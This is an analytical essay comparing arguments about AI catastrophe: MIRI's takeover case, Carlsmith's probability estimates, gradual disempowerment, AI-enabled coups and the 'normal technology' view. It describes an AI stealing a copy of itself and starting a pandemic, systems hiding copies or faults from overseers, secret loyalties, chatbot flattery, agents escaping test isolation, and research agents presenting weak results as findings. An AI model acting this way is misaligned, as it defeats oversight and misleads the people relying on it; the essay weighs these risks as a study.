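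Good scores don't show which goal a system has learned. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes an example from the book's online supplement, in which developers train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer red barns, but it might equally come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Each of these preferences produces a red barn during training, but they lead to different behaviour once the system is clever enough to get bright colours or approving looks some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but gave them a taste for sugar, fat and sex. Once people had the technology, they invented junk food and contraception.

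The fourth premise is that a superintelligence indifferent to people would cause their extinction, even without malice, because keeping them alive takes resources and restraint, and a system that gives human survival no weight has no reason to provide either. MIRI compares humanity to the crabgrass on a construction site. The builders don't hate the crabgrass and may never think about it, but they need the ground. Similarly, a superintelligence could find other uses for the matter and energy in air, water, sunlight and human bodies. It would also have a reason to remove people because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Even a system that saw no threat in people might build factories so fast that their waste heat made the planet uninhabitable.

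To kill everyone, the system would also have to be able to defeat humanity. At minimum, MIRI pictures a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, which gives them about two hundred years of thought every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down but expects them to design around the delay. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) replies that intelligence is not the same as power. In the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a system named Sable steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would make both steps harder.

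For the fifth premise, Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, whose faults often appear only after launch. In a review of their book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler points out that a space agency can at least try again if it spends a few more years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon. Harms attributes this confidence to years of searching for solutions and finding none, and thinks that a non-expert who finishes the book equally pessimistic has probably made a mistake. Much of the case for a 90% chance, rather than just a possibility, therefore depends on experience that readers can't check.

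### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Joseph Carlsmith (2021) reached a far lower estimate from similar premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy. He broke the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The table shows his figures and two recalculations, one with the first five probabilities lowered by ten percentage points and one with them raised by ten.

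| Claim | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that would seek power against their makers' wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
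| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six together** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is for an existential catastrophe, which he defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. People could survive such an event, so the estimate is not a probability of extinction.

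Ten points is a small change for guesses this rough, yet the highest total in the table is more than six times the lowest. Carlsmith found that his totals also varied widely, from about 1% with his low values for the premises to about 40% with his high values. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to above 10%.

The 5% and 90% figures are also estimates of different things. Carlsmith's includes a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070. If they can be built by then, his other five numbers multiply to about 8%. MIRI assumes that governments don't step in, while Carlsmith allows for people responding to early accidents. These differences explain only part of the gap, and much of the rest comes from the third claim, which Carlsmith puts at 40% and MIRI thinks is nearly certain under present methods. Carlsmith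 considered it plausible that strong selection against visible power-seeking during training would remove much of the problem. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the report's reasoning but called 5% "much too low".

### What multiplication hides

Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in such estimates the "multiple stage fallacy". Harms lists its three parts. People don't revise their estimates of the later steps enough after assuming the earlier ones. They forget that a disaster might happen without one of the steps. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so almost any event looks unlikely once they divide it into enough stages.

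Harms applies this to a philosophy blogger who reviewed the book and put the risk at 2.6%. The blogger gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that no near miss leads to a shutdown, and an 80% chance that the AI then succeeds. Harms objects that the third step relies on some of the same techniques as the second, even though the third step only matters if those techniques have failed. If the two steps were counted as one, with a 30% chance of failure, the total would be 8.6%.

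Dividing an estimate into stages can also exaggerate danger. Harms gives the example of an estimate that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Each figure seems cautious, but together they imply a 63% chance of extinction.

The opposite error, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, is to forget that every added detail makes a story less likely. Carlsmith defends his method with the related point that a direct guess at the conclusion can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since he already had the first answer in mind. He accepts that his premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. He also suspects that very specific visions of the future are usually wrong,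 and notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about it.

### Whether goals learned from people are close enough

Clara Collier disputes the third premise in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review in the magazine *Asterisk*. Today's most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. When they have acted badly, their apparent motives have been easy to recognise. Chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps people talking, which is profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an alien mind is Sydney, a 2023 version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Developers have since made such open hostility very rare. Collier adds that Yudkowsky predicted alien values in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and that he now bases the same prediction on the fact that they don't.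 Since one of its main supports has been reversed, the prediction needs an independent argument.

Kraus questions the comparison with evolution because AI companies can pause training, test the results and change the procedure, which no engineer could do with natural selection. The companies also have to satisfy customers and obey laws.

Harms accepts that AI developers, unlike evolution, have foresight and that this difference is important, but he doubts that companies have enough of it. Evolution did not prepare people for contraception because their ancestors never encountered it, and developers would have to prepare a superintelligence for technologies that nobody has invented yet. Harms also argues that if slaveholders had trained an AI by rewarding the answers they liked, it would have learned to defend slavery. In his view, no existing system is aligned, and today's models mostly look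 friendly because they are too weak to do much harm.

A more modest hope is that an AI would care about people at least enough to spare them a small share of its resources. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "caring about us in the right way is a narrow target." The training data includes the idea of free people getting what they want, but they doubt that an AI would adopt a preference just because it had read about one.

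Neither side has evidence that settles this, because the disputed system doesn't exist. MIRI argues that good behaviour in a system without power tells us little about how a system that could seize power would behave. Deception is a reasonable concern, but this argument makes the premise very hard to refute, because MIRI treats bad behaviour in current models as a warning and good behaviour as almost no reassurance. Collier's evidence deserves some weight because it shows that training on human text can produce recognisable motives and that developers can correct some bad ones. It doesn't show that the corrections would hold in a far more capable system, and Collier agrees that they might not.

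### One try or many

Collier objects mainly to the fifth premise. If AI improves gradually, developers can study and correct each generation, but they will have learned little from the weaker systems if it leaps from below human level to far above it. She finds only two sentences in the book on why a leap is likely. Yudkowsky says his argument doesn't depend on a leap.

In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, a defender of MIRI's position compared developing advanced AI to raising a dragon in a city. The owners can learn a great deal while the dragon is small, but once it is strong enough to burn the city, everything they learned has to carry over to an animal that can now kill them. This is true whether the dragon took a day or ten years to grow. Suppose two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. Careful owners might see early signs of twelve, imagine another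 six, and still miss the remaining six.

The critic in that exchange accepted that there will be a first time when failure is fatal, but denied that this makes failure likely. A machine built in America usually works in Australia too. The risk depends on whether the specific changes would break the specific safety method. The change is most worrying if the AI is already working against its makers, because it would then hide its faults until they could no longer stop it. If developers have prevented that, the critic saw no special reason for their methods to fail once a takeover becomes possible. The critic estimated that a three-year period with AIs of roughly human ability would cut the chance of a takeover to about a third.

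Those three years would be valuable partly because the AIs could work on alignment themselves, as they do in Plan A. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Harms compares the task to checking a proof, where understanding 90% of the steps doesn't make the theorem probably true. Kraus agrees that the difficulty is real but finds it hard to rule out an AI capable enough to help and safe enough to use. The objection weakens the fifth premise. There may be only one first encounter with a system that could take over, but developers can make many attempts before it, and the book doesn't establish that those attempts would teach them too little.

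Kraus also thinks the book leaves out how the world would react along the way. When the takeover story starts, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Kraus calls these assumptions unrealistic even by the standards of 2025, when AI companies already had to comply with laws such as the European Union's AI Act. This objection makes the story's careless world less plausible, but it doesn't weaken the premises, because tests and laws help only if they catch the fault.

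### Bargaining and being left alone

Some critics hope that a superintelligence would trade with people instead of killing them. By the economic principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone weaker. MIRI answers that this holds only while the stronger party gains more from trade than from taking what the weaker party has. When cars replaced horses, for example, people turned the surplus horses into glue instead of finding new ways to trade with them.

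In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares responds to the objection that many horses are still alive. He agrees that an AI that enjoyed having people around would keep them alive. But those horses survived because some people like horses, so the example leads back to the problem of giving an AI the right preferences.

The philosopher Will MacAskill has a more practical proposal, which he discussed in an interview with Rob Wiblin. Developers would train AIs to be very risk-averse, pay them for their work, and build institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. Such an AI might prefer a modest but certain reward to a gamble on taking over the world. This requires less of training than full alignment, since the AI could want strange things as long as it disliked gambling for them. But developers would still have to make the AI risk-averse, and a contract would restrain it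 only while a takeover might fail. The proposal therefore suits systems near human level better than the superintelligence in MIRI's argument.

Carlsmith also considers a scenario in which people share power with misaligned systems they can't remove, for instance because the systems have hidden too many copies of themselves. He thinks the situation would already be dire by then and doubts the arrangement would last, since a system with long-term goals would keep trying to gain more power. Kraus suggests that other AIs might prevent any one of them from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to make a deal among themselves and leave people out, as happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

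An AI might also leave Earth, since the universe holds far more matter and energy. MIRI answers that it would start here, use the nearest resources, and have reason to stop people from building a rival before it left. Those reasons would weaken if leaving people alive took very few resources and they posed no threat, so this step is less secure than the book's title suggests. Even then, people would survive only because the AI had no use for the planet, and they would have no say in whether that changed.

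### What its proponents would do

MIRI thinks extinction is avoidable. It wants the world to stop work on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that they can build it safely, which it thinks could take several generations of researchers. It has little faith in a well-funded crash programme, because too few people can tell a sound solution from a fatal one and many others would have strong incentives to oversell their own. As a first step, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" that would let them shut down advanced AI projects anywhere. Governments would have to track specialised AI chips and confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. A full ban would need an international treaty, since one country's restraint would not stop the others.

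Harms denies that this makes alignment research pointless. He works on AI that lacks ambition and accepts correction, and he hopes a ban would give such research time to catch up.

Collier objects that the remedy depends on the most contested parts of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This rule makes sense if a single AI could improve itself beyond anyone's control, but other safety groups think it would wreck the world economy and discard useful research. The blogger who puts the risk at 2.6%, an estimate Harms disputes, calls even that level insane and wants far more work on alignment, but does not want a policy based on the view that everything short of a ban is futile.

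## The case that people lose control without any attack

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to take it. MIRI, by contrast, wants a ban because it expects a superintelligence to overpower its makers. In the paper's account, companies, governments and private users hand over one task after another because AI does each of them better or more cheaply. Together, these decisions give up humanity's control, though nobody decides that it should be given up. A shorter version of the paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

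### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures mostly give people something close to what they want. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions have also always needed people to do the work, so they have had to keep them alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. This need is easy to overlook because no society has existed without it.

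Firms pay wages to attract workers and choose what to make based on what those workers buy. Full automation ends the wages. Unless people own capital or receive a dividend, they have little to spend, so firms earn more by supplying governments and other AI-run firms than by supplying households.

Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that democracy came from competition between countries rather than from moral progress. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies. If machines do the fighting and the work, a government gains much less by consulting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments live on oil or other resources instead of taxes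 on people's work, and so can more easily ignore what people want. The comparison is imperfect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the pressures that created them, though Norway still needs its citizens to work.

Rulers have also needed people to carry out repression. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and AI-controlled police and drones would remove that worry.

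Culture used to depend on people in a similar way. An ideology that stopped its followers from working or staying alive tended to disappear with them, but once machines do the work, a society could sustain such an ideology for much longer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that disputes much of the paper, accepts this point. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, and provide some of their companionship.

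### From lost influence to extinction

People could use their power in one area of life to protect their power in another, for example by voting to tax AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect these defences to weaken together. As AI companies get richer, they can spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and the favourable laws that result make them richer. Governments also gain AI tools for influencing what citizens believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise.

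Competition also puts anyone who holds back from handing decisions to AI at a disadvantage. Suppose two rival firms use AI, but one requires human managers to approve every important decision. If approval takes two days and the rival's AI decides in seconds, the cautious firm may lose business until it drops the rule or closes. A regulator could impose the same delay on both firms, but not on a foreign competitor or a foreign army.

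At first, people may grow richer while their influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need. An AI-run economy would compete with them for land, energy and minerals, and people with little income or political power could not outbid it or ban its purchases. They might lose farmland to solar panels, or have their air polluted by factories whose machines don't need it clean. They could die out from neglect without anyone intending it.

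This last step is the least secure. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks for concrete cases in which there would be strong incentives to do harmful things such as stop producing food. Kulveit and colleagues liken disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, but farmers keep cattle alive because they want them. Feeding everyone would take a tiny share of a vastly larger economy, so people would go extinct only if nobody who still had power cared enough to pay for their food. Zvi is more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if developers align AI with its users, and thinks people are unlikely to survive it for long.

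### Collapse by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route to disaster. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society over many years until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. A decisive catastrophe, by contrast, is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources, that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

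Her example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the promised basic income has fallen short, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Faked recordings have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and disinformation that was already circulating makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

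Kasirzadeh concludes that the study of existential risk should also cover surveillance, unemployment and disinformation, which researchers usually class as social problems. She wants a network of agencies to track how such harms combine, and central oversight of the most advanced AI. In her account institutions break down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may run very efficiently but stop serving people.

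Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. That explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent, and the world's economies recovered from the pandemic. Her scenario is therefore a better argument for a catastrophe with survivors than for extinction.

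### When a few people stay in power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if machines do all the work, the income they produce would go to the humans who own them. Even if AIs earned wages, owners could make more AIs until those wages fell to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. This points to extreme inequality, with most people losing influence while owners and rulers keep theirs. The notes include the possibility that all humans lose power even if alignment is solved, but offer a guess that this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

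In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic asked for one simple story in which shareholders, dictators and corrupt politicians all lose out. The critic also asked why a politician couldn't win by promising to stop if people were starving while the state built gold statues to AI gods. A co-author of the paper had already said that, of the critic's assumptions, the one about AI rights would probably fail first. If a powerful country let AIs own property, the income might no longer go to human owners. This is one way the story could happen, but it requires a legal change that owners would have strong reason to oppose.

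If the critics are right, a small group of people might end up with nearly all the power. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a group could seize that power on purpose. In the past, anyone who seized a country needed many soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them might refuse, leak the plan or change sides. Someone who controls enough capable AI could replace them all with systems that would do none of these things.

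Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify several ways to get into that position. A head of state or company chief could replace staff with AIs that openly obey the leader rather than the law. An insider could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which the systems might pass on to the successors they help build. Or a few people might keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while nobody else has anything comparable. To prevent this, the researchers want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to check systems for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to share access to the most powerful systems.

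Gradual disempowerment could leave owners as dominant as an intentional coup would. This could happen if they let markets replace everyone else's work, even if none of them planned to seize power.

This makes some of the hopeful endings doubtful, including the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which a committee controls an obedient superintelligence. The committee's members restrain one another, and everyone else lives well. But the public has no way to make the committee keep its promises. Workers can't threaten to strike because the economy doesn't need them, and if the army consists of machines, there are no soldiers to refuse orders. The basic income lasts only as long as the committee wants to pay it. A majority of members could also order the AI to remove the minority, and those who remained would then be tempted to do the same to one another.

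Making AIs more obedient can't solve the problem in this case, because their obedience causes it. *AI 2040: Plan A* instead lets aligned AIs refuse to launch missiles in a coup. But an AI that can refuse a tyrant can also refuse a legitimate government that wants to correct it, so developers would have to trust its judgement to tell the two apart.

A human coup could also help a misaligned AI. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to take power for them and could hardly have people supervise those systems. An AI with its own goals could then keep the power it had seized.

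### Whether people would notice and vote against it

Some critics think obedient AI would prevent the decline. People could ask their AIs where events were heading and how to avoid a bad outcome. Shareholders could vote against a risky reorganisation, and citizens could vote out a government that was making them irrelevant. Not everyone would have to follow this advice. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion argued that people who ignored it would lose influence once, while those who took it would keep theirs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people would have time to study a slow decline and enormous incentives to stop it.

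Another contributor proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI that gives unwise people what they want won't make them wise. Someone might prefer not to think about the distant future, or not to have a cherished belief questioned. An AI that respected that preference would be perfectly obedient and still let its user come to harm. If the AI overrode the preference, it might protect the user, but it would be steering a person it was supposed to obey.

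Relying on good advice can leave a person less able to do without it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this loss, measured against the person's original goals. Disempowerment is what the person could have achieved alone at the start, minus what they can now expect to achieve with the adviser. If someone could have reached a value of 10 alone and now expects 7, the loss is 3. Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can achieve less by ignoring the advice, even with unchanged goals. A benevolent adviser can make up for some of the loss. The model shows how dependence could trap people who still know what they want, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

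Duvenaud thinks even a perfectly aligned personal AI would not save its user. An assistant can describe someone's position accurately without giving that person any power to change it. A worker who is told the truth about automation still has to compete with the machines, and a company that understands the danger may still lose to a rival that ignores it. Critics answer that only a few governments and companies lead in AI, so coordination between them would not be very hard. This is a good answer to a decline that takes everyone by surprise, but a weaker one to a decline that people can see and can't agree to stop. It also holds only while governments still have to respect votes.

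### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He accuses both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. The feedback loops they describe only make the danger worse, but he expects other feedback loops to counteract it.

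People act on what they believe a technology will do, just as customers who believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. They also organise against new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike for rules on its use. Jedlička thinks workers displaced by AI may be better able to organise than earlier ones because many are highly skilled professionals. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost jobs or autonomy.

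Jedlička also expects the outcome to vary between countries. The European Union's labour protections might soften the shock, while China's government can control the technology and the public discussion of it. Individuals could also react differently. In one experiment he cites, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and people who grow up with such companions might defend them. Others might feel that AI was restricting their freedom and rebel.

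Jedlička calls the most extreme possibility a "social singularity", an upheaval that people cause because they expect superintelligence, perhaps before it exists. This upheaval could prevent superintelligence from ever being built. He gives no probabilities, and he accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest broke out.

This makes an unopposed decline less likely, but doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers lost, though later generations of workers won concessions through strikes and votes. Strikes work only when employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers lose that leverage as automation advances, so resistance would have to come early. Jedlička himself warns that a failed uprising could strengthen the people already in power.

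### Telling decline from ordinary change

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, how many important company decisions it makes, how much popular culture it produces, and its role in lawmaking and policing. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many such figures measure only how much people use AI. If AI writes all of a programmer's code, the programmer may have lost control of the work or may simply be getting more done. Interviews with the people involved could help distinguish the two cases.

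*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tries to make this distinction for individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for exchanges that might distort a user's view of reality, or lead to value judgements that weren't the user's own or actions that conflicted with the user's values. It didn't count following advice as harmful in itself. It found severe risks of this kind in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. That is mildly reassuring about individual users but is little evidence about institutions. A company's staff could each use AI sensibly while the company as a whole came to depend on decisions that nobody there could overrule.

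Waiting for obvious harm could be a mistake. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might give up authority before anyone detects the small losses of control that led to it. It suggests that long-term studies might find these losses earlier.

The most useful evidence would come from attempts to reverse a decision. In ordinary technological change, people who dislike the results can still take a task back, tax the winners or ban a product, even if this is expensive. Under gradual disempowerment, they would still vote and file complaints, but with less and less effect whenever their wishes conflicted with the interests of AI-run institutions or their owners. Researchers could compare countries as taxes on labour shrink to see whether majorities still get laws that the AI industry opposes. An army or a ministry could also try running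 for a month without its AI. If it couldn't, its leaders would no longer be able to switch the AI off, even if humans still signed every order.

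## The case that neither outcome is near

Even the slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs machines that can do most of the work people do now. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such machines are decades away and that people can stay in control along the way. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They reject the utopian and catastrophic forecasts because both treat AI as something like a separate species that shapes its own future.

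Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Both changed almost everything, but gradually and through decisions that people and organisations made. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say what comes after the next few decades, since they argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers. They therefore claim that neither outcome is near, but they don't rule out either one later.

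### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor call a new AI method an invention, a product built on it an innovation, and the spread of that product through society diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same ideas, Narayanan uses software as the example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the innovation. Individuals then start making simple apps with the editor, and much later software might adapt to each person who uses it. Invention can be sudden, but the later steps take longer because they require people to change their habits, firms to reorganise and legislators to rewrite rules.

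Electricity is the main precedent for this view. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, its gains hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. A tool from the health software company Epic predicted sepsis well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly flagging cases that doctors already suspected. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

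Many people can have access to AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor added that nearly a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. These figures are too old to describe 2026, so the argument now depends more on the mechanism than on them.

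Critics also dispute the mechanism. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against both slow diffusion and strict speed limits on progress. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier inventions. The precedent has an obvious weakness, because an AI that learned and adapted as well as the best humans might be able to redesign a factory around itself, which an electric motor can't do.

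### Intelligence and power

MIRI argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could defeat them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" hides a gap in that argument. They think the relevant quality is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people owe more to knowledge and tools than to biology. Modern humans are physically much like their prehistoric ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI should be compared with people who are using AI. They doubt that AI alone would be well ahead of such people in most fields, though chess is an exception because raw speed decides it.

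"AI as Normal Technology" makes two predictions that could prove its argument wrong if they fail. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that evolution never pushed human forecasting to its limit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the paper, replied that human ability isn't fixed by biology and improves as people's tools do. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. For example, an AI that talked people into giving to charity wouldn't refute it, because people often give willingly.

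Narayanan and Kapoor think greater capability leads to loss of control only if the system also gains power. They would therefore keep capable systems from becoming powerful, whereas alignment researchers mostly try to make powerful systems safe. Engineers already know many ways to limit a system's power: give it access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action because, like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect that the person would start approving actions without checking them or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. Instead, they expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI systems and specifying what those systems should do.

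They also expect companies that control their AI poorly to lose out in the market. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that this didn't happen with social media, where it is hard to trace harm to a product. They leave military AI out of the essay, which is a large omission, since military rivalry drives much of the plot in *AI 2027*.

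According to the 2025 guide, controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That now looks overconfident. In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 AI agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated for a cybersecurity test the month before, had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Better containment might have stopped them, but OpenAI was one of the most experienced AI developers in the world and was running a security test at the time.

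### Why they prefer resilience

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the position but rejects the half about safety. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the two halves need separate arguments. A hospital has to reorganise before it benefits much from AI, but a criminal doesn't. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

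One response is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. This has partly worked for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI. The basic methods are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Governments would have to license each release and restrict downloadable models, then tighten the rules as AI improved. A single advance that made training much cheaper could still make these controls ineffective.

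Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society better at withstanding attacks and recovering from them. For years, freely available automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and they became a standard part of defence. In biology, governments could screen orders for synthetic genetic material and track dangerous substances, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. They expect a rough transition for schools, hospitals and power grids, which are poorly defended now. They also admit that governments have done little, because resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, while a president can restrict a company without their help.

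Resilience works only if enough people survive to recover. It suits hacking and most disease outbreaks, but it doesn't address MIRI's claim that the first serious failure could be the last. Kapoor and Narayanan can dismiss that claim only if they are right that AI won't acquire enough power to cause such a failure, so their preference for resilience depends on their argument about control.

### The revised position

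Kapoor and Narayanan set up a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) takes a position between two camps. The first, which includes AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The second treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. In medicine, the first camp predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how trials could be made faster. They cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of the first camp, which is a little unfair because he discusses such bottlenecks at length.

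The 2026 statement keeps the central claim of the 2025 essay, that organisations set the pace of change and resilience comes first. But the essay said that keeping control of AI would not need drastic policy, while the statement calls for "dramatic institutional change". The essay also expected change to take decades, and none of the statement's four theses gives a timescale.

Narayanan and Kapoor's largest shift concerns AI that automates AI research. In 2025 they gave this little space because they thought that limits in the outside world would hold however good the technology became. They now put measuring progress towards it first on their research agenda. They say they take it seriously because their model of progress differs from that of most people who forecast it, and they want early warning if they are wrong.

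### Work that a computer can check

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but nobody can score the choice of a research question so simply. If they are right, rapid gains on benchmarks are weak evidence of how soon AI could run a laboratory or a company.

Their best evidence is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team, which includes Narayanan, took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

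The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They tested good ideas on tiny datasets and presented the weak results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A second run with an OpenAI model failed in nearly all the same ways.

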